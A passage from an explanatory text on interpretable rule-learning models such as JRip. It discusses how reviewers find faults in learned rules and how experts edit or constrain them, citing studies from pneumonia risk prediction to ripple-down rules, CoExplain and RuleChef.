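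The method measures how much an attribute matters by removing its conditions from a rule and counting how many more negatives the rule then covers. In the invented table of 300 positives and 1,200 negatives, the rule "A and C" covers 94 positives and 7 negatives. Without C, it would cover 120 negatives, raising the share of negatives covered from 0.6% to 10%. Multiplying that increase by the share of positives the full rule covers (31%) gives C a relevance of 0.03. The thickness of a line combines the relevance of the two attributes it connects with the quality of the rule, across all the rules. An attribute's importance, which sets the size of its circle, is the total across its lines, including a loop for its own contribution.

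On a well-known diabetes dataset, glucose was the most important attribute for all four methods tested, including RIPPER. The decision tree linked glucose mainly with age and body mass index, while RIPPER had a stronger link between glucose and the number of pregnancies. Sirocchi and Verda also define a distance between two graphs, which a reviewer could use to compare rule sets from different seeds.

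The graphs leave out thresholds and the direction of each condition. A graph could show that asthma matters for predicting survival, but not whether the rule applies to patients with asthma or without it. The reviewer would still have to read the rule to notice the problem. Sirocchi and Verda did not test whether the graphs help people find faults.

### What reading the rules misses

In the pneumonia project, the rules exposed only some of the problems. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that graphs the risk for each attribute. In those graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for much the same reason as asthma. Caruana adds heart disease and believes the neural network had learned these patterns too. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so people could not have found those two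 problems by reading its output. When people use rules as a guide to what another model has learned, the absence of a bad rule is weak evidence that the other model is safe.

The asthma problem could also have been hard to see in JRip's rules. They would predict death, with survival as the default, so "asthma lowers the risk" could not appear as a rule. At most, a rule for death might include the condition "the patient does not have asthma", which is easier to overlook. Or the rules might not mention asthma at all, and patients with asthma would get the default prediction because they rarely met the other conditions. To find such faults, a reviewer can run the records of groups that experts consider high-risk through the model and count how many patients get the default prediction.

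Some faults come from information missing from the table. The pneumonia table had no column for the treatment patients received, so no rule could mention it. The doctors had to supply that explanation.

Deleting a suspicious column doesn't necessarily help, because other columns can act as proxies for it. Caruana warns that removing asthma, chest pain and heart disease from the data would not solve the problem. For example, the data also included wheezing, which a learner might use to pick out some of the same patients, and the pattern would then be harder to recognise.

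Leaks can be even harder to notice, because they often produce sensible-looking rules. A leak is information in the training data that nobody will have when the model has to decide. The data in the 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues included each patient's length of stay and hospital costs, but the researchers did not use these as inputs because nobody knows them when a patient arrives. If they had, a rule that predicts a bad outcome for long stays would have been accurate and believable. The 1997 study has a less obvious leak. Its measurements were the most abnormal values from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital, though the model was supposed to help decide whether to admit the patient. A rule that includes "systolic blood pressure is below 60" doesn't show whether someone measured the pressure on arrival or a day later.

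The class labels can be misleading too. In the ventilator study, a case counted as a success only if the clinicians took the child off the ventilator. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore mainly predicts when clinicians choose to do so, not whether an earlier attempt would have worked. A reviewer could find every rule plausible and still miss this, because the fault is in how the outcome was defined.

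### Whether seeing the model helps people notice errors

People can also miss a mistake when they can see all the information they need to find it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the apartment's attributes. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the model's prediction.

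People were better at working out what the model would predict when it was transparent and had few attributes. But those who saw its weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as its predictions for apartments with unusual features. The researchers think seeing the weights may have overloaded people with information.

The experiments did not include rules, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect with them. A person checking one JRip decision needs to read only the rules up to the one that applies, and does no arithmetic. The participants were also judging individual predictions, whereas the pneumonia team had time to discuss the whole model with doctors. The result is most relevant to someone like a loan officer, who sees a rule beside each decision and must judge whether the decision is sensible. A short, clear rule could draw the officer's attention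 to its conditions and away from something odd elsewhere in the applicant's file. One precaution is to have the officer read the file and write down a judgment before seeing the rule.

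## Changing a rule by hand

A reviewer who finds a fault in a JRip model can correct it in a text editor. Cohen (1996), who invented RIPPER, found that it filed e-mail about as well as an older method that weights words, but thought the rules might suit a system whose users can extend or modify what it has learned. Such a change takes seconds to type, but its full effect is harder to work out because each rule in a list decides only the cases that the rules above it leave over.

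### Which cases change hands

An edit can move a case from one rule to another. The prediction for that case changes only if the two rules predict different classes.

| Edit | Cases that change hands |
| --- | --- |
| Delete a rule | Each case the rule decided goes to the next rule that covers it, or else to the default rule |
| Add a rule | The new rule takes the cases it covers from the rules below it |
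| Delete a condition | The rule also takes cases that failed only this condition, if no higher rule covers them |
| Add a condition | Cases that fail the new condition go to the rules below |
| Move a threshold | The rule gains or loses cases with values between the old and new thresholds |
| Change the class | None, but every case the rule decides gets a different prediction |
| Swap two neighbouring rules | Only cases that both rules cover |

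In a two-class JRip model, every rule except the default predicts the rarer class, so a prediction changes only when a case moves to or from the default rule. The direction of most edits is therefore easy to foresee. Adding a rule or deleting a condition can only increase the number of cases predicted as the rarer class, and deleting a rule or adding a condition can only reduce it. Changing the class of one rule makes the effects of edits harder to foresee, because the list then has rules for both classes and their order matters.

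Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences*, give a small model that can illustrate reordering. It predicts that married people approve of a certain issue, women approve, men don't, and anyone else (the default rule) does. With the rules in that order, the model makes two mistakes on a table of 14 people. If someone moves the rule about men to the top, the prediction changes only for the two married men, who both approve, so the model makes four mistakes. Changing the class of the default rule would have no effect, because the table lists everyone as male or female and no case reaches that rule.

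### Deleting a rule from a loan model

Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 held-out loans, 200 of which are bad (the borrower did not repay). Rules 1 and 2 both predict a bad loan, and the default rule predicts a good one. A loan officer dislikes rule 1 and deletes it.

| | Loans decided before | Wrong before | Loans decided after | Wrong after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 1 | 100 | 15 | – | – |
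| Rule 2 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 24 |
| Default rule | 820 | 55 | 880 | 104 |
| Whole model | 1,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 128 |

Of the 100 loans that rule 1 decided, 40 also satisfy rule 2, so the model still predicts that they are bad, and 36 of them are. The other 60 now go to the default rule, which predicts that they are good, but 49 of them are bad. The edit therefore creates 49 errors and removes 11, and accuracy falls from 91.0% to 87.2%.

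The officer could not have calculated this from the printout. Rule 1 was right about 85 loans and wrong about 15, which suggests a loss of 70 correct predictions and an accuracy of 84.0%. The actual loss is 38, because rule 2 also covers many of the same bad loans. The printout doesn't show this overlap.

Rule 2 also seems to have improved. Its error rate has fallen from 25% to 20%, though nobody has touched its text. Half as many loans again now depend on it, and an expert who approved rule 2 after looking at its 80 loans has never seen the 40 new ones. An edit is local in the text of the model but not in its effects. (In a model that adds up the weights of its rules, a deletion instead changes the total for every case that the rule covers.)

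Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018), in *A Multi-Objective Anytime Rule Mining System to Ease Iterative Feedback*, accept that experts could modify RIPPER's rules, but object that the implications for performance would be unclear. Their task was harder than the loan example. Using 730,674 records from a software company, they looked for parts of code changes that reviewers could safely skip. The same problem may be visible in several parts, and a reviewer has to notice it only once. Skipping one of those parts may therefore do no harm unless the rules also skip the others, so nobody can judge an edit by checking each record separately. They wanted a system that analyses how each manual change affects the reviewers' effort and the number of problems reviewers would still find.

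### Testing an edit

The bank in the example used held-out loans, which are as necessary for testing an edit as for testing the original model. The original rules were fitted to the training examples, so they have an unfair advantage there over any rule an expert writes. An edit that does slightly worse on the training data may do better on new cases.

Only the cases whose predictions change provide evidence about an edit. Deleting rule 1 changes 60 predictions, 49 for the worse and 11 for the better, which is far too lopsided to be chance. If another edit changed six predictions, four for the better and two for the worse, the evidence would be weak, because an edit that makes no difference on average would do at least that well about a third of the time. On a table as small as the sonar data, with 69 held-out echoes, many edits will change only a few predictions, too few to tell whether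 the edits help. The expert can still read the changed cases one by one, which is often more informative than the overall accuracy.

If the expert tries dozens of edits and keeps those that raise the held-out accuracy, some of those edits will have raised it by luck. The final accuracy will then be too optimistic, for the same reason that JRip's training counts are. The designer can avoid this by setting aside another group of cases and testing the rules on it once, after the editing.

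Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Suppose the officer adds a rule that moves 30 loans from "good" to "bad", and only 10 of them are actually bad. Accuracy falls by one percentage point. But if a bad loan costs the bank five times what a good one earns, avoiding the 10 bad loans saves as much as 50 good loans would earn, while the bank gives up the earnings from 20 good loans.

An edit is harder to judge when the held-out data contain the fault it is meant to correct. Suppose staff at the bank's northern branch replaced overdue loans with new ones and recorded the old loans as repaid. The branch's loans look safe in the records, so JRip gives rule 1 the condition "the loan is not from the northern branch". An officer who knows about the practice deletes this condition, and rule 1 now covers 30 loans that the default rule used to classify. According to the records, 6 of these are bad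 and 24 are good, so accuracy appears to fall from 91.0% to 89.2%. If 20 of those 24 were really overdue, the model is now right about 26 of the 30 loans, up from 4 before the edit.

This correct edit would make the model score worse on the held-out data, as would a doctor's removal of the asthma pattern from a pneumonia model. More data from the same records would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Evidence from elsewhere would help, and since the edit affects only 30 loans, the bank could read the files for those loans.

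### Adding an exception instead

Some experts correct a system by adding exceptions to its rules instead of rewriting them. In the 1980s, the Garvan Institute in Sydney used a system of handwritten rules, GARVAN-ES1, to add clinical comments to laboratory reports. It was among the first four medical expert systems in routine use, but it was frustrating to maintain. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) recounts how this experience led Paul Compton and R. Jansen to develop the exception-based method, called ripple-down rules.

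The method rests on a view of expertise that Compton and Jansen set out in 1990. According to UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, a university page on the method, they argued that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion. What experts do is justify it, and the justification depends on the context. The method therefore never asks for a general rule about frogs or thyroid disease, only for a reason why this case differs from an earlier one. A correction works like this:

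1. The expert sees a case with a wrong conclusion and gives the right one.
2. The program finds the rule responsible and displays its cornerstone case, which is the case that led someone to write that rule.
3. The expert chooses a feature that distinguishes the new case from the cornerstone case.
4. The program attaches an exception with this feature to the old rule and stores the new case as the exception's own cornerstone.

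Richards illustrates this with animals. One rule concludes "frog" if the animal croaks, and its cornerstone is a frog. Then a toad arrives, which also croaks. The expert might point to its short back legs, and the system gains the exception "if it has short back legs, it is a toad". The program tests this exception only on animals that croak, so it can't affect a leopard. In the purest versions of the method, nobody deletes or changes a rule.

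An exception can have a different effect from an extra condition. Suppose 12 of the loans that rule 1 decides have a guarantor, and 10 of them are good. If the officer adds the exception "if there is a guarantor, predict a good loan", the model gets 10 more loans right and 2 more wrong, and its accuracy rises to 91.8%. If the officer instead adds the condition "there is no guarantor" to rule 1, the 12 loans move down the list, and rule 2 may label some of them bad again. To get the effect of an exception in a JRip model, the officer can add a rule directly above rule 1 that predicts a good loan when all of rule 1's conditions hold and there is a guarantor.

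The stored cases help guard against damage. In a passage that Richards quotes, Compton and Jansen recheck every cornerstone case whenever someone changes the system's knowledge. *Paul Compton's home page* even defines the method by the requirement that a change must not degrade the system's previous competence. But the check covers only the cases that once prompted a rule. In the loan model, it could easily miss the two bad loans that the exception now labels good. A large held-out set is a stronger test. However, an expert has looked at every cornerstone case, and the method can start without a table of labelled examples.

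When experts never rewrite existing rules, early mistakes stay in the structure. In another version of the animal example, the expert has written a rule that any animal with black spots is a leopard. The toad has black spots too, so the expert adds an exception for short back legs. The rules now define a leopard as an animal that has black spots and doesn't have short back legs, which is not how a zoologist would define one. Someone who was allowed to edit the original rule would have changed it instead, for instance by adding that the animal growls.

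### Two thousand rules, then sixteen thousand

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that a trainee pathologist built its roughly 2,000 rules, about 200 of them before the system went live and the rest after. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using it because a new information system could not exchange cases with it.

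Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree, turned the idea into a product. It allows several conclusions for one case, which PEIRS did not. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives these figures:

| Measure | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Sites | Over 90 |
| Separate rule systems built by users | Over 800 |
| Patient reports a year | Over 28 million |
| Rules in the largest system | About 16,000 |
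| Median time for a pathologist to add a rule | A minute or two |

In one system that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The total was at most about 100 hours, or two minutes per rule. Company logs analysed in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) show that experts kept adding rules after years of use, and did so quickly however large the system had become. This is good evidence that experts will correct rules as part of their ordinary work if each correction is small and starts from a case in front of them.

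There is less evidence that the resulting reports are right. Beamtree (2023) describes a study of over 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories, which released 85.4% of them without a pathologist's check. This shows how far the laboratories trusted their rules, but not how often the rules were wrong. Most of these figures come from the company or from people close to it, and Compton owns a small share of it.

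Experts can maintain 16,000 rules, too many for anyone to read as one model, because they need to understand only one path at a time, from the top rule through its exceptions to the conclusion. But they lose the overview that makes a short JRip list attractive.

Handwritten rules like the pathologists' can be combined with the rules JRip learns from data. Compton describes using ripple-down rules as a wrapper around another system, whose answer stands unless an exception overrides it. A bank could therefore leave its JRip model unchanged and add the officers' exceptions on top. In 2023, Compton and colleagues used such a wrapper for credit risk, writing rules for training cases that a learned model got wrong because the training data contained too few similar examples. JRip is likely to have the same weakness, since it can leave out rare patterns.

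Handwritten rules may also carry over better to new settings. IBM researchers cleaned up Indian street addresses with ripple-down rules, a commercial tool and two learned models. All four did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better than the others on addresses from all of India.

### What ordinary users ask to change

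In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) studied people with much less at stake than pathologists, who are experts with a strong interest in their own reports. The researchers gave 13 students without a background in computer science printouts of e-mails that had belonged to an employee of the energy company Enron. Two programs from Weka had sorted 122 messages into four folders. RIPPER put 75% of them in the folder the employee had chosen, and naive Bayes, which weights words, put 60% there.

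Each student spent 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation: the RIPPER rule that had chosen the message's folder, a list of the most important words, and a similar message from the same folder. One rule filed a message under "Resume" if it came from a particular colleague. Another filed it under "Personal" if it did not contain "Enron", "process", "term" or "link". Messages that matched no rule went to "Enron News".

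| Students, out of 13 | Rules | Words | Similar message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found it the easiest to understand | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Liked it best | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Predicted the folder for a new message correctly | Nearly all | Nearly all | 4 |

When the researchers asked why the program had filed a message as it did, most students who had seen rules answered with a rule, and some came close to the actual one. But students who understood the rules didn't always find them convincing. One student preferred to see similar messages rather than "a bunch of rules with no reason behind it".

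The students could propose any change, and they made 331 suggestions across the three kinds of explanation. Of these, 53% were to use a different word or stop using one, which for RIPPER means adding or deleting a condition. Another 12% concerned how much a word should count. Neither program could carry out some suggestions, such as giving special treatment to messages from the company's chairman, because the programs had no information about who the chairman was. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the programs could incorporate about half of the suggestions without fundamental changes.

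Even a simple suggestion can be hard to place in a rule list. One student wanted messages containing "changes" and "policy" to go to "Enron News". If this rule came just before the default, it would change nothing, because the default folder is already "Enron News". If it came earlier, it would catch messages that later rules send to other folders, and the student had no way of knowing which messages.

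About one in five of the students' corrections introduced an error. They overruled the programs on 28% of messages, correctly on 22% and wrongly on 6%. On another 22% of messages, both the student and the program disagreed with the employee's choice of folder. The employee may have had information that the student lacked, or may have misfiled some of the messages, so some answers counted as mistakes may have been correct.

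Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, then tested whether the suggestions would have improved accuracy. They used only two of the folders, with 50 messages for training, 11 with feedback from the students and 371 for testing. The baseline learned only from the students' corrected folders. One alternative turned the suggested words into constraints on the weights in naive Bayes. The other, called user co-training, treated each student's words as a second classifier, which helped to choose ten unsorted messages to label and add to the training data. These are the average accuracies:

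| Feedback on | Program | Corrected folders only | Constraints | User co-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | Naive Bayes | 64% | 59% | 77% |
| Similar messages | Naive Bayes | 64% | 61% | 68% |
| Rules | RIPPER | 72% | Not tested | 72% |

The constraints made the program perform worse, partly because students often suggested words whose importance it had already learned, such as "enron" for "Enron News". User co-training with feedback on words helped 11 of the 13 students, and it helped most where the baseline had done badly. With feedback on similar messages, the gain was not statistically significant, and one student's accuracy fell from 65% to 30%.

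The suggestions improved some poor classifiers, but even the best result was barely better than a constant guess. A program that always answered "Personal" would have scored 76%, because 283 of the 371 test messages belonged there.

Accuracy barely changed after feedback on the rules, and for seven of the nine students in that comparison it didn't change at all. The students' suggestions reached RIPPER only through the ten extra training messages, and nobody added or deleted a condition in its rules, so the result doesn't show whether editing them would help. Stumpf and colleagues had concentrated on naive Bayes partly because changing how RIPPER chooses and prunes conditions would have been much more complicated. Editing the printed rules directly would have avoided changing the algorithm, but each edit would still have needed a place in the list and a test on held-out messages.

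## Learning again around an expert's corrections

A manual correction may last only until the next training run. Suppose the loan officer deletes the condition "the loan is not from the northern branch", and a month later the bank adds new loans to its records and retrains JRip. The old records still show the branch's overdue loans as repaid, so JRip will probably put the condition back. The officer would have to notice this and delete the condition again, in a list whose other rules may also have changed.

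Baum and colleagues objected that nobody could tell how changes to RIPPER's rules would affect performance. They wanted the learner itself to take corrections into account, so that experts could require some rules, forbid others, and see the effect of each change. Several later systems also account for corrections when learning, but they differ greatly in how they handle corrections that contradict the data.

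### Accepting and rejecting rules during the search

Baum and colleagues' program keeps searching in the background and never settles on one rule set. It scores each candidate on how much effort the reviewers would spend, how many problems they would still find, and how complex the rules are. It keeps the Pareto front, the rule sets that no other candidate beats. One rule set beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

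For example, suppose three rule sets are equally complex. The first lets reviewers skip 30% of the code but miss 2% of the problems, the second lets them skip 40% but miss 5%, and the third lets them skip 25% but miss 3%. The first two remain candidates because the choice between them depends on what the company values. The third is dropped because the first is better on both measures.

An expert can look at the current front at any time and respond in several ways:

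- **Accept a rule.** The program adds it to every rule set on the front, recalculates their scores and includes it in all later rule sets.
- **Reject a rule or a pattern.** A pattern can be as broad as every rule that uses a certain attribute, or that tests it in a direction the expert considers wrong. Rule sets with such rules disappear from the front, and the search stops producing them.
- **Propose a rule set.** The program keeps it if nothing on the front beats it, and also tries to improve it.
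- **Correct the data.** The expert can list the records that a rule set gets wrong, then delete a faulty record or change its class.

Because the program recalculates the scores, the expert can see how much an accepted rule lowers them and undo the decision if they fall too far. The bank's officer could also correct the northern branch's records, which would remove the cause of the conflict, but someone would first have to find out which of those loans were really overdue.

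Baum and colleagues used the program at the software company. In their paper, they describe its design but don't measure whether the experts' feedback improved the rules.

### Constraining what the learner may write

*GuideR* (Sikora, Wróbel and Gudyś, 2018) did measure how much such requirements hurt performance. GuideR grows and prunes rules one at a time, much as JRip does, but produces a decision set that combines its rules' predictions by voting. Before training, the expert can specify complete rules that must appear, conditions or attributes that the learner should try first, and others that it may not choose. Required and preferred items override prohibitions, so a forbidden attribute can still appear in a required rule. Pruning never removes anything the expert specified.

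The test data came from coal mines. Each of the 2,584 examples describes one eight-hour shift and is labelled by whether a strong seismic bump occurred in the next shift, as it did for 170 of them. Sikora and colleagues trained GuideR without guidance and with six different sets of instructions. The score below is the geometric mean of the share of dangerous shifts and the share of safe shifts that the model classifies correctly. Each p-value is for the comparison with the unguided score.

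| Instruction | Dangerous shifts caught | Score | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | 0.708 | – |
| Use only two fixed rules, both on the number of pulses at the most active sensor | 49% | 0.627 | 0.01 |
| Use the number of pulses at least once for each class | 62% | 0.711 | 0.90 |
| Use three favoured attributes together in at least two-thirds of the rules | 58% | 0.690 | 0.42 |
| Use one of the mine's hazard ratings in every rule | 42% | 0.580 | below 0.01 |
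| Avoid four attributes from the underground listening system | 64% | 0.701 | 0.65 |
| Avoid the attributes from the seismometers | 56% | 0.622 | 0.02 |

Some instructions barely lower a model's score. The unguided model used the number of pulses in 47 of its 67 rules, yet forbidding that attribute and three related ones lowered the score by only 0.007. Other attributes evidently carried much of the same information. An expert who distrusts an attribute may therefore be able to ban it with little loss in score, even if it appears in many rules.

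The instruction to use the hazard ratings, which come from methods that mining experts developed, hurt performance the most. Sikora and colleagues had expected these ratings to be among the most important attributes, but the model that had to use them missed 58% of the dangerous shifts. The researchers chose the learner's settings by running it without guidance, which slightly favours the unguided model but is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

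When the expert and the data disagree, GuideR almost always follows the expert. It skips a preferred condition only if adding it would leave the rule covering too few examples that earlier rules had missed. Measuring how much an instruction reduces the model's performance requires training the model with and without it, as Sikora and colleagues did.

JRip has no such options, but a designer can imitate two of them. To forbid an attribute, the designer can delete its column from the table. To require an expert's rule, the designer can put it at the top of the list, remove the examples it covers and run JRip on the rest. Removing examples can change which class is the rarest, so the designer should check which class the new rules predict.

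### Adding a layer and leaving the model alone

Sometimes a correction has to take effect before there are any data to support it. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lender that approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The lender then lowers the age limit to 26. All the past decisions reflect the old limit, so retraining on them would only teach the model the old policy.

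The system leaves the model unchanged and stores the user's correction separately. A rule learner first produces rules that approximate the model, and the user edits one of them. Suppose the user lowers the age limit in a loan rule, and a 28-year-old applicant meets the new limit but not the old one, along with the rule's other two conditions. The system changes her age in the input to 31, just past the old limit, and runs the model again. If the model now approves her, age was the obstacle and she gets the loan. If it still rejects her, perhaps because of her debts, the rejection stands.

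Daly and colleagues call this a soft constraint. A simple filter that approved everyone who satisfies the new rule would ignore the debts, because the rule doesn't mention them. For cases such as legal requirements, the system can instead apply the user's rule as a hard constraint, whatever the model predicts. It returns both answers, along with the user's rule and the change it made to the case, so the user can see any disagreement.

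The soft version would suit the northern branch well. When the officer deletes the condition about the branch, the system treats a northern loan as if it came from another branch, so the model's answer is based on what it learned from branches with accurate records.

This works only if the rules are close to what the model does. If the model starts approving people at 33, changing an applicant's age to 31 won't get them approved. Two users' edits can also contradict each other, and Daly and colleagues assume they don't.

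The experiments simulated an expert's corrections on four public datasets, using rules learned from all the data, including the test examples. This probably made the corrections look better than a real person's would. Soft constraints usually did better than hard ones and improved on the unaided model between training runs. Hard constraints did best only on a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, where exact rules decide the class. When the underlying model had learned from only 2% of the data, soft constraints soon fell behind a model that kept retraining on newly labelled examples, because a model trained on so little data also predicts poorly on altered cases.

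### Turning a rule into training examples

Experts can also correct a model by changing its training data. *FROTE* (2022) uses feedback rules to guide oversampling, which adds examples of kinds that are too rare in the training data. A bank could add invented northern loans that satisfy the rest of rule 1, label them bad and train again. This method works with any kind of model and needs no extra layer afterwards.

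However, the model still learns from the old examples as well as the new ones, so it may follow the rule only partly. With logistic regression on a table of cars, agreement with the feedback rules rose by about 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the F-score, a measure of accuracy, fell by about 0.02. With random forests on the same table, agreement rose by less than 0.02 and the F-score didn't change. In both cases, the spread of the results was larger than the average gain. In the bank's case, the outcome would depend on whether the designer added enough invented bad loans to outweigh the false records. The officer's rule would appear in the finished model only if the learner happened to rediscover it.

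Experts have long corrected models by labelling examples, but a rule can convey much more at once. *SWIRL* (Yetiştiren, Kang and Kim, 2025) presents a tool that learns rules for grouping the warnings that bug-finding software produces. A simulated user needed an average of 11.8 interactions to bring the rules to 80% on a measure of agreement with the user's judgments when judging whole rules, compared with 17.8 when judging one warning at a time.

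People who tried the tool found that steering a learner indirectly can be frustrating. One of the 14 participants said the time it took to get the rules they wanted cancelled out the efficiency gained. Several wanted to write rules from scratch.

### Turning a user's rules into a neural network

In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), participants could write their own rules. The researchers first gave 14 students a simple editor and asked them to build decision trees to predict people's income, house prices and heart disease. For each task, the students started from a guideline tree and could see their own tree's accuracy as they worked.

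Most students preferred their own rules, even though the guideline trees were more accurate. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". But students had trouble improving their rules, and one gave up on hers after four rounds of changes and started again. Help with thresholds was among the most common requests, because students often knew which attribute mattered but not which cutoff value to use. They also wanted suggestions for reorganising a tree without losing its main idea.

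Chen and colleagues then built CoExplain, which keeps the user's rules as a starting point and adjusts them to the data. It does this by turning the rules into a small neural network. The top rule of the diabetes model, "glucose is at least 132 and body mass index is at least 30", shows how:

1. Each condition becomes a pair of units. For glucose, one unit outputs nearly 1 when the value is well above 132 and nearly 0 when it is well below, and the other does the opposite. The threshold is an adjustable number inside both units.
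2. A further unit represents "and". If the units for the two conditions output p and q, it outputs max(0, p + q − 1). This is 1 when both are 1, and 0 when either is 0.
3. If several paths through the tree predict the same class, an output unit adds up their values and stops at 1. This represents "or".

The network starts out equivalent to the user's rules, but it can learn. Its units' outputs change smoothly, so the program can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering the threshold of 132 would reduce the error. With yes-or-no conditions, the program couldn't tell which way to move the threshold.

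The user chooses how much CoExplain may change. The cautious option adjusts only the thresholds, and the user can lock any of them. The rule might come back with a glucose threshold of 127, but it would still test glucose and body mass index. The other option can also add, remove and rearrange conditions. It minimises

error on the data + λ₁ × difference from the user's predictions + λ₂ × difference from the user's tree

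where the last difference is the number of insertions, deletions and changes that separate the two trees. Two sliders set the weights λ₁ and λ₂, so users can decide how far the data may pull the model away from their own version.

To show the result, CoExplain trains a new decision tree to imitate the network. It displays this tree next to the user's, with the accuracy of both and a list of the changes, and the user can accept all or some of them. The new tree agreed with the network on about 97% of cases, so the explanation didn't match the model in the other 3%, whereas a user who reads an edited JRip model is reading the model itself.

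### Reading, editing and co-editing compared

In the main study, 43 students, most of them from fields other than computing, each used one of three versions of the program. One group could only read the model's tree, another could edit it by hand, and the third had CoExplain. To make the model disagree with the guideline given to participants, Chen and colleagues split each dataset into two parts with different patterns. They trained the original model on one part and the guideline tree on the other. Participants then tried to predict the model's answers for 20 cases in each of the three tasks, before and after seeing the tree.

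| Average result | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted the model's answer: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Predicted the model's answer: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Predicted the model's answer: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
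| Changes separating the tree from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing operations | – | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Rounds of editing | – | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

The first three rows are for predictions made with the tree in view. Without the tree in view, people who had edited the model were right 81% to 89% of the time, compared with 61% to 67% for people who had only read it. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the generation effect, in which people remember things better when they have produced them themselves.

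The three groups were predicting the outputs of different models, though. People who had edited a tree were predicting a model based on their own rules, while the read-only group had a tree that contradicted the guideline they had just learned. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of writing rules from the benefit of having a model that already agrees with you.

Users' manual edits lowered accuracy on the original data by 19 percentage points, and CoExplain recovered about half of that loss. The gains on the guideline data are harder to interpret because the overall difference between the groups across the three tasks was not statistically significant, and participants had the guideline tree to copy from. In practice, experts don't have a matching dataset to confirm that their knowledge is right.

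CoExplain's clearest advantage over manual editing was that people needed less than half the time. Participants accepted about 90% of its suggested changes. Some had good reasons to accept. A pharmacy student, for example, took advice on maximum heart rate because the range was unfamiliar. Others deferred to the program. One accepted a complete reorganisation because "I think the AI will just give me a better one", and another stopped insisting on an attribute after CoExplain had repeatedly removed it. The high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the suggestions were right.

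Chen and colleagues also estimated that, on the heart disease task, a model would need to learn from 148 labelled patients to match the guideline as well as the average CoExplain user's model did. Labelling those patients at 6.6 seconds each would take about 16 minutes. The labels came from the guideline tree itself, and real diagnoses would take a doctor much longer.

All the trees were small, with at most four levels and five attributes, and the participants were students. How doctors or loan officers would use such a tool is still unknown.

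### One sentence of feedback for each faulty rule

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) lets people correct rules in ordinary language. A large language model writes the rules, and only the rules run afterwards, as in Kumar and colleagues' learner. In the main test, the rules were text patterns for finding personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. One pattern looks for "no." followed by a case number such as 6210/73.

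RuleChef improves its rules in rounds. It runs them on labelled text, groups their mistakes and asks the language model for a patch, which may change, add or delete rules. People's comments on individual rules go into the same request. RuleChef then tests the patch on held-out text and keeps it only if the F1 score doesn't fall or precision rises. (Precision is the share of marked phrases that are correct. F1 combines it with the share of correct phrases that the rules find, and 100 is perfect.)

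In one comparison, adding the test on held-out text raised F1 from 63.2 to 83.5 for dates, quantities and codes, and from 38.2 to 44.4 for names, places and other types that depend on meaning. Without the test, the language model tended to write patterns that fitted only the mistakes it had just been shown.

For the repair experiment, Kovács and colleagues read the finished rules and found three faults. The rule for quantities matched case numbers such as 1432/03, the rule for codes missed case numbers that stood alone, and a rule for people's initials matched ordinary abbreviations. They wrote one sentence of feedback about each fault. The repair took 92 seconds and two calls to the language model.

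| Type of information | Feedback | F1 before | F1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates and times | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic attributes | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

Only the improvement for quantities is convincing. Kovács and colleagues ran the experiment once, and scores from repeated runs vary by about 3 points in either direction even for the more regular types. The other changes could easily be due to chance, including the drop for demographic attributes, a type nobody had criticised.

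Reading the quantity rule exposed a fault that testing had missed. The rule had matched only two phrases in the held-out text, both correctly, so its measured precision was 100%. When two rules conflict, RuleChef allows for small samples by using a cautious lower estimate of precision. At the usual 95% confidence level, this estimate is 0.34 for a rule that is right 2 times out of 2 and 0.89 for one that is right 95 times out of 100. This moves a doubtful rule down the order but doesn't explain what is wrong with it, which a person who knows what a case number looks like can do in one sentence.

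However, a person can't override RuleChef's test on held-out data. Measured against the bank's records, the loan model has a precision of 81% and an F1 of 76 for bad loans before the officer's correction for the northern branch. After the correction, precision falls to 72% and F1 to 74. RuleChef's test would reject the correction, even though the officer is right and the records are wrong.

### Checking the edit itself

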